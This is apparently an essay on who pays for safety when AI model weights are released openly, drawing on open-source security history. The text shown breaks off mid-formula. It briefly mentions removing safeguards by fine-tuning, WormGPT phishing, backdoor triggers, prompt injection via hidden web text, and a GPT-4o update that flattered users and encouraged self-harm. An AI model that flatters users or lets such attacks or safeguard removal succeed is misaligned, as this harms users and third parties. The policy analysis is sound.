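# Who pays for safety when AI model weights are released openly

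## What does releasing model weights change, and who bears the costs?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, where the provider can monitor use, filter requests and answers, and withdraw access. ChatGPT and Claude are hosted, while Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight.

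Open release has made capable AI cheap to study and build on. It has also given the same tools to people who want to cheat or attack others, and the losses fall mostly on people who neither made the model nor chose to use it. Those who bear the losses have little say in whether a developer publishes its weights or how much it spends beforehand to make misuse harder.

### What a developer publishes

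Weights are the numbers a model learns during training and uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Producing them costs far more than copying them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two open-weight models has about 117 billion parameters, and training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. The resulting file is about 61 gigabytes, and the model runs on a single data-centre processor. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

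The biggest open-weight models are much harder to run. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and put its weights on Hugging Face, a public repository for such files, in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to a news item on the Chinese site IT Home (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, 2026). Home computers probably can't run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) infers that the added risk of misuse from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That seems right for now, though fraudsters can also rent computing power.

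The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several steps between a model that never leaves the company and one that anybody can rebuild: access through an app, access through a programming interface (an API, which lets other software send requests to the model), permission to adapt a hosted model, downloadable weights, and weights together with training data and code. For most models that people call "open source", developers release only the weights. Releasing the weights matters most for misuse because a person who has them can run the model privately and train it further. Developers often attach licence terms that forbid harmful uses, but these are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

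### What the developer gives up

Release ends three powers that a developer has over a hosted model: monitoring its use, enforcing filters and withdrawing it.

A provider that monitors its service may notice an account that drafts thousands of bank warnings in an afternoon, and can ask who the customer is. The developer of a downloaded model doesn't see such activity. Filters are separate programs that check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. Developers can publish them alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use them.

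Developers cannot withdraw a model once they have released its weights, and nobody has found a replacement for that power. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Hugging Face can take a file down, which the *International AI Safety Report* counts as a real barrier for casual wrongdoers, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. Releasing a corrected version also has limited effect, because it helps only where people choose to install it.

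A developer can release a hosted model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public, so waiting keeps both options open. People on opposite sides of the debate accept this. Anthropic, which keeps its own models hosted, made the point in a July 2026 statement. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an AI Frontiers article that favours open release, concedes that it may be impossible to withdraw a model whose dangers are discovered late.

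Hosting does not guarantee safety either. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) quotes a July 2026 letter, signed by 235 companies, which warns that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Companies still host open-weight models for paying customers after release, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. But a host can control only its own customers. Someone it turns away can look for a less strict host or run the model privately, and neither is possible when a single company holds the only copy.

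Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they may leave dangerous material out of the training data. These protections are part of the weights and are released with them, but identity checks, monitoring and filters run on the provider's servers and are not. To reflect this difference, OpenAI published a "model card" for gpt-oss instead of its usual "system card". It also told businesses that they might have to add safeguards to match those of its hosted products.

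According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training can undo the safeguards built into any model's weights, so the realistic aim is to make them hard to remove. Safeguards that meet this aim are called durable, and experiments are needed to establish how durable the existing ones are. Tse and colleagues report that even ordinary customisation with harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

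### Externalities, public goods, free riding and marginal risk

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that causes it. When a household decides how often to light its wood stove, it considers the price of the wood but probably not the smoke its neighbours breathe. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly argues that AI companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm falls on third parties, and less still when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The usual remedies are liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay afterwards, and regulation, which restricts the conduct beforehand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that nobody can make an actor bear a cost without first tracing it to that actor. Open release makes this tracing harder because the developer keeps no record of who did what.

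A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can easily be excluded. A street lamp lights the pavement for every passer-by, whether or not they pay the tax that funds it. Published weights fit the definition well. One more download takes nothing from earlier users, and there is no practical way to keep anyone out. (The computing power needed to run the model is an ordinary private good, and people pay for it.)

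Free riding means benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. If the front-door lock of a block of flats breaks, every tenant is safer once someone replaces it, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to call the locksmith. The lock may stay broken for weeks even though every tenant would have been willing to pay a share.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. OpenAI considered this kind of risk before it released gpt-oss-120b, when it tested whether the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities available in open models. The company trained a version of the model for harmful biological tasks and compared it with existing open models. On most tests, at least one of those models performed nearly as well without any such training, and OpenAI concluded that the release would not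 significantly advance those capabilities.

The *International AI Safety Report* points out a weakness in this reasoning, which is that small additions accumulate. Each new model may add little to the one before it, but a long series of them can add a lot. How much a model adds also depends on what it is compared with. A model that adds little to what other open models offer may add much more to what a person could do with hosted models and a search engine.

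### Who gains and who loses

Releasing weights has substantial and widely spread benefits. Tse and colleagues list outside scrutiny, research that requires access to the weights, private use on users' own machines, adaptation to languages that large companies neglect, and less dependence on a few firms. Casper and colleagues write that releasing DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Developers gain adoption and outside improvements, though CSET notes that they may lose paying customers to their own free product.

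The table compares these gains with the losses for five parties. A defender here is a person or organisation that uses a model to prevent or repair harm, for example by patching software. A third party is someone affected by a model who neither develops nor uses it. The last two columns concern a safeguard against misuse, which is the deliberate use of the model to harm other people.

| Party | Gains from release | Loses from release | Gains from a safeguard | Loses from a safeguard |
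|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Adoption, reputation, outside testing and improvements | Some revenue; control over use | Less exposure to blame, lawsuits and new rules | The cost of building and testing it; perhaps some useful capability |
| Ordinary user | Low price, privacy, freedom to adapt the model | Automatic fixes and the provider's own protections | Little, except as a possible victim | Some legitimate requests that the model refuses |
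| Malicious user | A capable tool that nobody can monitor or cut off | Almost nothing | Nothing | Time, money and effort spent on getting round it |
| Defender | A tool to inspect, adapt and run on its own systems | Ground to attackers who have the same tool | Fewer or weaker attacks to deal with | Help with legitimate work that resembles an attack |
| Third party | Indirect benefits, such as research and cheaper services | Money, privacy or safety when somebody misuses the model | Protection from some of that harm | A share of any benefits that the safeguard blocks |

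The developer pays for the safeguard and ordinary users put up with its side effects, while most of the protection goes to third parties.

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes WormGPT, a tool built on the open model GPT-J, which criminals used to write malicious software and convincing phishing emails (messages that trick the recipient into handing over money or passwords). Suppose a fraudster uses a more recent open-weight model to email 10,000 small firms, posing as a supplier and asking each to pay its next invoice into a new account. A bookkeeper at one of them transfers 8,000 euros. She has never used the model and has no contract with its developer, and she will probably never learn which model wrote the email, or whether a model wrote it at all. The developer does not know that the fraud took place. If the fraudster had used a hosted model, the provider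 would have been able to monitor its use, and might have noticed the pattern and closed the account.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fraudster emails 10,000 firms. Ten would pay him if he wrote every email by hand, 14 if he used the models already available, and 15 if he used the newly released one. The marginal harm of the new release is one victim, although AI as a whole accounts for five. A developer that looks only at its own contribution can truthfully call it small, and so could the developers of the earlier models.

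The victims do not organise to pay for prevention because each firm's expected loss is small. On the same figures, fifteen losses of 8,000 euros come to 120,000 euros, which is worth some effort to avoid. But the firms cannot know in advance which of them will fall for the email, so each of the 10,000 faces an expected loss of 12 euros. A safeguard in the newest model alone would be worth only 80 cents to each firm, because the fraudster could go back to an older substitute (another model or tool that gives roughly the same capability). No firm will approach a developer over amounts this small. The safeguard is also a public good, because if one firm paid for it, the other 9,999 would be protected for free.

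An open-weight model can be a public good and also cause a negative externality. Both happen because the developer cannot stop anyone, including fraudsters, from using it. In its July 2026 statement, Anthropic described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. That qualification makes sense as policy, but the economic definition does not require it. A public good can be free for all to use and valuable to most users, while a few use it to hurt people.

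Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Private or Public*, tried to measure this mixture by scoring five model families on three counts: how little one person's use interferes with another's, how hard it is to exclude people, and the balance of benefits and harms to others. On the average of the three scores, the open-weight families Llama (0.77) and Qwen (0.63) ranked above Claude (0.54), Gemini (0.52) and ChatGPT (0.38). The exact order deserves little weight. For instance, Qwen scored only 0.30 on the first count, which Zhang and Zhang estimated from API limits and user numbers, even though people who run their own copies of the weights don't interfere with each other's use.

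More generally, their third count doesn't reflect how harms are distributed. In its basic form it is (X⁺ − X⁻) / (X⁺ + X⁻), where X⁺ stands for the benefits to others and X⁻ for the harms. A model with benefits of 9 and harms of 1 gets 0.8 whether the harm is many small annoyances or the ruin of one firm, and whether or not the people harmed share in the benefits. A release can score well on this measure and still leave the bookkeeper 8,000 euros short, with nobody obliged or even inclined to compensate her.

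A company that runs shared software with a security hole may itself be robbed through that hole, so it has its own reason to help pay for the repair. But the developer who published the model and the many people who use it honestly have a much weaker reason, if any, to pay to prevent a loss like the bookkeeper's. That leaves open who has a reason to pay for preventing harm to others.

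## Why do users of open-source software have a reason to pay for its security?

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, use, change and pass on. Firms rarely write a whole program themselves. They build on free libraries, which are ready-made code for common jobs such as encrypting a connection or compressing a file. Over 96% of codebases contain some open-source code, according to Domenech Burin's *Measuring the Invisible* (2026). A bank and a games company may well run the same library, so a flaw in it exposes them both.

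When one user fixes a flaw and the project's maintainers (the people who decide what goes into the code) accept the fix, every other user can install it for free. Firms often do this work for selfish reasons. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of the chipmakers Intel and AMD, which maintain the parts of the Linux operating system that support their own hardware. Other Linux users benefit from that work without paying for it.

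How much reason a firm has to pay for security depends on how much of the loss from a breach it would bear and whether it can expect someone else to do the work.

### The "many eyes" argument

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known reason for expecting users to find and fix flaws. In *Release Early, Release Often*, an essay on how Linus Torvalds ran the early Linux project, Raymond wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that if enough people test a program and work on it, they will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Many people can search for bugs at the same time with little coordination. They also have different skills and use the program in different ways, so a bug that baffles one person may be easy for another.

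The contributors Raymond describes select themselves. They send in fixes because they use the software and have taken the trouble to learn how it works. They have the same interest as Intel and AMD, though many of them contribute time rather than money.

The argument holds only if people examine the code, and security flaws prompt them to do so less often than ordinary bugs do. Users notice when a program crashes, but a security flaw causes no trouble until somebody exploits it, so years of normal use may not reveal it. According to *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, an essay about a 2014 flaw described below, thousands of large companies used the faulty code for free and none took the time to review it.

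Attackers also have an easier task than defenders. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagined a large program with a million bugs. Each year, a well-funded defender finds 100,000 of them and a part-time attacker finds one. After the first year, there is only a 10% chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug. Anderson allowed that the defender's odds improve if one fix removes many bugs at once, or if the part of the program that matters for security is small enough to check completely.

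AI models now find real flaws faster than maintainers can deal with them, whereas Torvalds told Raymond that finding a problem was a bigger challenge than fixing it. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a library for encrypting internet traffic, now receives roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. The change began in spring 2026, when AI companies started giving selected organisations models that are good at finding flaws, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. An executive at the security company Chainguard told Poireault that banks had used such models to find flaws they were not equipped to fix.

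In May 2026, Torvalds complained that the Linux project's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Raymond had thought duplicated effort was almost never a problem for Linux, but his argument relied on people looking in different ways, which is less true when many of them run the same model.

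The argument is weaker still for AI models. Nobel and colleagues accept that outsiders can test an open-weight model and publish what they find. But if the developer keeps the training data private, outsiders can't reliably trace a fault to its origin or contribute a proper fix, as they can with ordinary open-source code.

### A thousand firms and one flaw

Users may not pay to fix a flaw even when they can fix it and would all gain from the fix. Suppose that 1,000 firms use the same library, and that each expects to lose $10,000 from a flaw in it. Together they expect to lose $10 million, so a fix that costs $1 million would leave them $9 million better off as a group. But no firm would pay for the fix alone, because it would spend $1 million to save $10,000.

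If all 1,000 firms shared the bill, each would pay $1,000 and avoid a $10,000 loss. But a firm that pays nothing gets the same repaired library. A smaller group could still benefit from funding the repair. If 200 firms paid $5,000 each, each would come out $5,000 ahead, while the other 800 would avoid the $10,000 loss without paying. Each of the 200 would rather be among the 800, so somebody has to spend time persuading them to pay.

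Funding a fix is much easier if one user is large. Suppose one of the 1,000 users is a cloud company that bears a fifth of the $10 million loss, or $2 million. It could pay for the whole $1 million fix and still be $1 million better off, whatever the others did. Any firm that bears more than a tenth of the loss has reason to act alone, because its share is more than the fix costs. This may partly explain why a few very large technology companies repeatedly appear among the donors to open-source security.

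### Three ways in which efforts combine

The example treats the fix as a single purchase, but firms also choose how much effort to make, and protection depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three cases, in which protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the weakest effort or the best one. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these cases to computer systems.

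In Varian's model, xᵢ is the effort of firm i, cᵢ is the cost of one unit of that effort, and vᵢ is what a working system is worth to the firm. F stands for the combined effort and P(F) for the probability that the system works. More effort raises this probability, but each further unit adds less than the one before. Each firm chooses its own effort to make the following as large as possible:

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

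This expression leaves out the system's value to other firms, which is why voluntary effort can fall short. The table gives the formula for F in each case. The software examples are illustrations, and real systems mix the three cases.

| Case | Combined effort F | Who free rides | Whose choice sets the level of security | Software example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Everyone except the firm with the most to gain per unit of cost | The firm with the highest v/c | Hours spent searching for unknown flaws |
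| Weakest link | min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Nobody, since a firm that does less also lowers its own protection | The firm with the lowest v/c | A product built from many libraries, where one bad library is enough to let an attacker in |
| Best shot | max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Everyone except the firm that makes the best effort | The firm with the highest v/c | One correct fix for a known flaw |

Under total effort, a firm keeps adding effort until the next unit costs it more than it gains. The firm with the highest v/c wants the most security. Once it has bought that much, no other firm has a reason to add more effort.

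In a hypothetical example of this shortfall, ten firms share a library that is certain to fail if nobody maintains it, and a failure would cost each firm $300,000. Each programmer hired to maintain it costs $100,000 and halves the remaining risk. The first programmer would save each firm an expected $150,000, so one firm hires one. A second would save each firm only $75,000, so nobody hires a second and the risk stays at 50%. Together, the ten firms would gain most by hiring four programmers, which would cut the risk to about 6%. With 100 firms, the best number rises to eight, but one firm still hires one programmer and the other 99 hire none.

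Varian proves in general that, among identical users, voluntary effort stays the same as their number grows, while the best level of effort for the group keeps rising. A library with a million users may therefore be no better protected than one with a thousand, although far more depends on it.

The work may also fall to the firm with the most at stake, even when another firm could do it more cheaply. Varian finds that total effort is never higher when firms decide in turn than when they decide at the same time, and it can be lower. When they decide in turn, a firm that values security highly can sometimes refuse first and leave the work to a firm that values it less and will do less.

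In the weakest-link case, extra effort by one firm is useless if another does less, and any firm that cuts its effort suffers for it. If the firms are identical, they can reach the best level of security without outside pressure, though they may get stuck at a lower level because each expects little of the others. If they differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs limits everyone's security. In open-source software, this could easily be a volunteer who maintains a small library, earns nothing from it and has no product that depends on it. A large firm would then do better to pay that volunteer than to spend more on its own code.

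Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add up, and worse under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments with people whose results strongly agreed with these predictions. In Varian's model, however, the shortfall is no worse under best shot than when efforts add up. This seems to be because Varian assumes that each firm can buy any amount of effort at a constant price. Under that assumption, one firm already does all the work when efforts add up, so relying on a single firm under best shot doesn't make the shortfall worse.

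### What firms paid after Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL disclosed on 7 April 2014, let attackers read private encryption keys remotely. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, cites an estimate that it exposed between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites. OpenSSL was also the default encryption library on Android, and manufacturers shipped more than a billion Android devices that year.

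The OpenSSL project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had no full-time developers, according to Walden. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* reports one full-time developer, and adds that the project had some other funding and sometimes turned money away. Almost 1,500 reported problems were waiting for an answer. A German graduate student, working as an unpaid volunteer, had introduced the Heartbleed flaw by mistake in 2011.

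A few weeks later the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pay for work on neglected software. eWeek's *Heartbleed a Year Later* reports that it raised $5.5 million from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and other firms. The money paid for two full-time developers and a code audit at OpenSSL, and separate donations paid for two more developers. Google also started its own version of OpenSSL for Android and its Chrome browser. This roughly fits the 1,000-firm example for a very large user, though Google directed the work towards its own products.

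OpenSSL improved a great deal. By December 2014 it had grown from two main developers to a team of fifteen, four of them full-time and paid. Between 2014 and 2016 people found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, only five of them in code written after Heartbleed. Over the next three years new reports fell to about seven a year, and their average severity was lower than before 2014. When Walden checked the code at the end of 2019, most of the improvements had lasted.

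OpenSSL's recovery is good evidence that a neglected project can be revived, but weaker evidence about what money alone can do, because the funding arrived together with worldwide attention and many new contributors, 60% of whom made only one change to the code. Few libraries will ever get that much attention. OpenForum Europe expected the donations to OpenSSL to dry up without regular campaigning. *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, a more recent essay, argues that technology firms gave money at moments of crisis, and never enough for such complex code.

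### Log4Shell, XZ and the newer funds

The next big shock came in 2021 with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintained Log4j, a free library that programs use to record their activity. The flaw put a wide range of services at risk, including Twitter and the game Minecraft. In 2022 Amazon, Google and Microsoft committed money to Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds security work. By March 2026 it had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). The German government also set up the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, with contracts starting at €50,000 per project.

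Domenech Burin, who works for the agency that runs the German fund, tried to measure the effect of its grants by comparing 12 code repositories from four funded projects with an estimate of how they would have developed without the money. The estimate was based on 62 similar, unfunded repositories. Developers made about 144% more changes to the funded code than the estimate implied, and people opened about 249% more issues, such as bug reports and requests. The grants had no statistically significant effect on the number of contributors, new releases or closed issues. It seems that the same people did more work, and the number of unresolved issues may have grown.

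These figures come from very few projects and have wide margins of error, and Domenech Burin treats them as showing the direction of the effect, not its precise size. The grants also had different aims, with one for clearing old bugs and another mainly for new features. Still, the result fits with other research. Money helps less if nobody is free to do the work, and *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) notes that donations do not consistently lead to more development.

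The attack on XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing files, exploited this shortage. Nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux used XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in small, useful fixes. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) describes how the lead maintainer, Lasse Collin, then came under sustained social pressure and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in the code, which gave secret access to computers that ran it.

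Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several projects, but *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight changes to XZ that contained malicious code, so reviewers had little to find. The first compromised version came out on 24 February 2024, and Debian went back to an older one on 28 March, about five weeks later. That was quick compared with Heartbleed, which went unnoticed for more than two years. But the openness that let people inspect the code had also let Jia Tan take charge of it. XZ fits Varian's weakest-link case well, because firms were exposed through a library that hardly anyone had thought about, however much they had spent on OpenSSL.

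The sums have grown since then. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from seven donors, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two Linux Foundation bodies, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), manage the money. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, warned in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams. Since May, Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* programme has also paid for security engineers to work inside projects such as PHP and the Linux kernel. They check reports and help to write fixes, which seems to address the shortage of people better than giving projects money. In Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, Ulises Gascon expects about 100,000 published vulnerabilities in 2026 and writes that mostly unpaid volunteers handle those in open-source projects.

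Steady funding is still missing. OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) reports that downloads from package registries, the public sites where developers get libraries, grow by 30% to 50% a year while funding stays flat, and that often two or three people run a whole registry. In September 2026, twelve years after Heartbleed, the OpenSSF's board, which speaks for large firms that use these sites, called this unsustainable and said the firms intend to pay as customers. This is only a promise so far, but if they keep it, it will be a real change, because a registry can charge heavy users for better service in a way that the author of a free library cannot.

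### When insecure software harms outsiders

Security flaws can also harm people other than the software's users. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, could expose the passwords of people who had accounts on affected websites. If the flaw in the 1,000-firm example also cost the firms' customers $5 million, fixing it would be worth $15 million in total. The firms would still weigh the cost of the fix against only their own $10 million loss, unless customers sued or left.

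In some cases the user loses almost nothing from poor security. Attackers can take over thousands of poorly protected home computers and use them to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Anderson, who credits the point to Varian, wrote that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics* describes a similar argument from 2000, in which Camp and Wolfram treated insecure computers as an externality, like air pollution.

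Anderson's evidence on cash machines suggests that these incentives affect what firms do. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The European banks had less to lose from fraud, so they grew careless and suffered much more of it, even though they spent more on security. The countries differed in other ways too, so the rules on disputes may not explain all of the difference.

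Insecure software and misused AI models therefore differ in degree. A firm has a strong reason to fix a library that protects its own bank account, a weaker one if the library protects its customers' data, and hardly any if the only danger is that someone will use its computers against a stranger. Misuse of an open-weight model is close to this last case, since the losses fall mainly on people like the bookkeeper.

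## Why do users of open models have less reason to pay for preventing misuse?

A security patch protects the computers of the firm that installs it, but a safeguard against misuse has to be in the copy of the model that the wrongdoer is running. If a fraudster uses an open model to write fake invoices, a company that runs the version of that model with the strongest safeguards will still receive them.

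Users of an open-weight model can't protect themselves from misuse by improving their own copies. They could help the developer pay for safeguards before release, but most have little reason to.

### Why the users don't pay

In the example of 1,000 firms with a faulty library, the obstacle was free riding, and all the firms would have gained from a binding agreement to split the bill. Suppose instead that 1,000 firms use the same open-weight model, and that fraudsters will use it to steal $10 million from other people. A $1 million safeguard that prevented this would be as good a bargain for the world as fixing the library. But it would save the firms nothing, so they would vote against paying for it even if nobody could free ride.

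Some of these firms may receive fraudulent invoices too, but they face that risk as members of the public, whether or not they use the model.

The firms may even prefer a model without the safeguard. A model trained not to write phishing emails may also refuse to write a practice one for a security team to send to staff. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of people who make nude art with an image generator. These users lose something they value if the developer issues a version that refuses to produce it.

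Malicious users are the ones a safeguard needs to stop, and they have the strongest reason to avoid it. If the developer later publishes a safer version of the model, honest users may switch to it, but their switching doesn't protect anyone from a fraudster who keeps the old one.

Seger and colleagues wrote when many developers were applying open-source software practices to AI models. They accepted that publishing software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers can often find a flaw without seeing the code, a patch normally removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates spread the patch quickly. They expected highly capable models to differ in all these respects. Publishing a model would teach attackers much more about how to exploit it, fixes would tend to be partial because nobody fully understands how the models work, and users might never install them. They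 tentatively concluded that openness would favour attackers more in AI than in software.

Seger and colleagues pointed out that a software update normally makes a program work better and protects the person who installs it, while a safety update to a model often takes abilities away. Users who want those abilities have a reason to stay on the old version, and sometimes to keep quiet about risks they have noticed. Raymond's "many eyes" argument, by contrast, relied on users who wanted flaws reported and fixed.

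The contrast with software is not perfect. Seger and colleagues noted that users of open-source software also often fail to install patches, either because they don't know about them or because an update would break something else. But these users are careless or busy and would usually be glad to have the problem fixed, whereas a fraudster using an open model would not want its misuse prevented.

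### What the developer would pay

If users won't pay, the cost falls on the developer. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a simple formula for what a private developer would try to maximise when it chooses how to release a model:

U = π − χ × J

Here π is the developer's profit, J is the harm to others (with later harm counting for less), and χ, the internalised share of harm, is the fraction of J that the developer bears. Commey uses the formula to introduce a larger model of when release benefits society. The calculation for society also includes the benefits to everyone else and subtracts all of J.

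Suppose a safeguard costs the developer $1 million to build and test, plus $0.2 million in lost use because some people switch to a less restrictive model. It prevents $10 million of harm to outsiders, so society gains a net $8.8 million, whatever χ is. The developer gains only χ × $10 million, so it adopts the safeguard only if χ is above 12%. If χ is 5%, the developer would give up $1.2 million to save itself $0.5 million.

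Honest users may also lose something when the model refuses their requests, which would reduce society's gain. But they would have to lose $8.8 million before the safeguard stopped being worthwhile.

Developers also decide how much to spend on safeguards. Suppose the model would cause $20 million of harm without safeguards, and the developer can take a series of steps, each of which costs it $1.2 million and halves the remaining harm.

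| Step | Harm it prevents | Harm that remains | Developer takes the step only if χ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 million | $10 million | 12% |
| Second | $5 million | $5 million | 24% |
| Third | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | 48% |
| Fourth | $1.25 million | $1.25 million | 96% |

A fifth step would prevent only about $0.6 million of harm, so society does best with four. A developer that bears a fifth of the harm stops after one step and leaves outsiders with losses of $10 million instead of $1.25 million. It can still truthfully say it has done some safety work, which is one reason the existence of safeguards is weak evidence that there are enough of them.

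These thresholds also depend on how well the safeguard works. If half of the $10 million in harm comes from people who would remove the safeguard or use another model, the safeguard prevents only $5 million of harm and χ has to exceed 24%. If it prevents less than $1.2 million, society is better off without it, and the developer is right to leave it out. So a low χ is a good explanation for a missing safeguard only when an effective one exists.

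Commey does not estimate χ, which probably varies a lot by type of harm. A developer could expect lawsuits, hearings and the loss of business partners if its model helped someone carry out a terrorist attack, but almost no consequences from an invoice fraud that nobody connects with the model.

### Which kinds of safety users want

Users have reasons to pay for other kinds of safety. Anderson and Moore argued in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that systems are most likely to fail when the people who guard them don't suffer from the failure. One of their examples was medical records software. Hospital directors and insurers buy it, and they care more about managing accounts and controlling costs than about patients' privacy. By the same reasoning, we can sort the safety problems of an open-weight model by who gets hurt.

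| Problem | Who is harmed | Do users have a reason to pay for a fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answers or faulty code | The user, and often the user's customers | Yes |
| A hidden backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when it meets a secret trigger | The user who runs the model | Yes |
| Malicious inputs, such as instructions hidden in a web page that the model reads | The user whose files or accounts the model can reach | Yes |
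| Offensive or biased answers from a company's chatbot | The company's customers, and its reputation | Partly |
| Help with fraud | The people who lose money | Hardly any |
| Sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people) | The people shown | Hardly any |
| Help with making weapons | The public | Very little, since each user is a tiny part of the public |

The first three problems follow the same pattern as open-source software. If a bank builds its customer service on an open-weight model, and text hidden in an email can make that model reveal account details, the bank will want a fix and will install one, but it may wait for another bank to pay for it. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products rely on a few open models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them at once. That gives many firms a shared interest in repairs, much as Heartbleed did.

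Casper and colleagues offer some evidence that developers respond to what users want. They read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025. Six mentioned filtering the training data for safety, though some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training the model to resist the removal of its safeguards, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of what the model could do after hostile modification. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had all published separate "guard" models to serve as filters, which protect a company that chooses to run them but not the public, since a fraudster can choose not to.

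The same researchers looked at image and video models that people commonly use for deepfakes. Only the reports for FLUX and Wan mentioned filtering the training data for safety, and no report mentioned any of the other protections.

This fits the sorting by beneficiary, but there are other explanations. Casper and colleagues stress that developers may have done work they didn't report. Methods for making safeguards durable are also immature, and developers may have left them out because they doubted the methods would work. However, Casper and colleagues say that private companies currently have limited incentives to research such safeguards.

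Even where users would benefit, they may not pay for quality they can't see. Anderson and Moore borrow an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they might offer the average of $1,500. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, and the price soon falls to about $1,000. A firm choosing a model to download has a similar problem, because it can't easily tell whether a model contains a backdoor. Open weights help a little, since outside researchers can examine the model and publish what they find.

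### Tsoy's model of a market for safer AI

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much safety work companies will do when accidents cost them money. Tsoy assumes that one provider hosts a model and sells access to several competing firms, which use it to cut their costs. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with AI chatbots, and an accident might be a chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

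The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety work to do on the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much more safety work to do for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

Everyone tries to maximise profit and anticipates the later steps. Tsoy assumes that the agencies bear the cost of accidents, through lost reputation or fines, and that the provider bears none directly. The cost to agency i of each unit it sells is

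cᵢ = a + b / (kᵢ + n^ρ)^β

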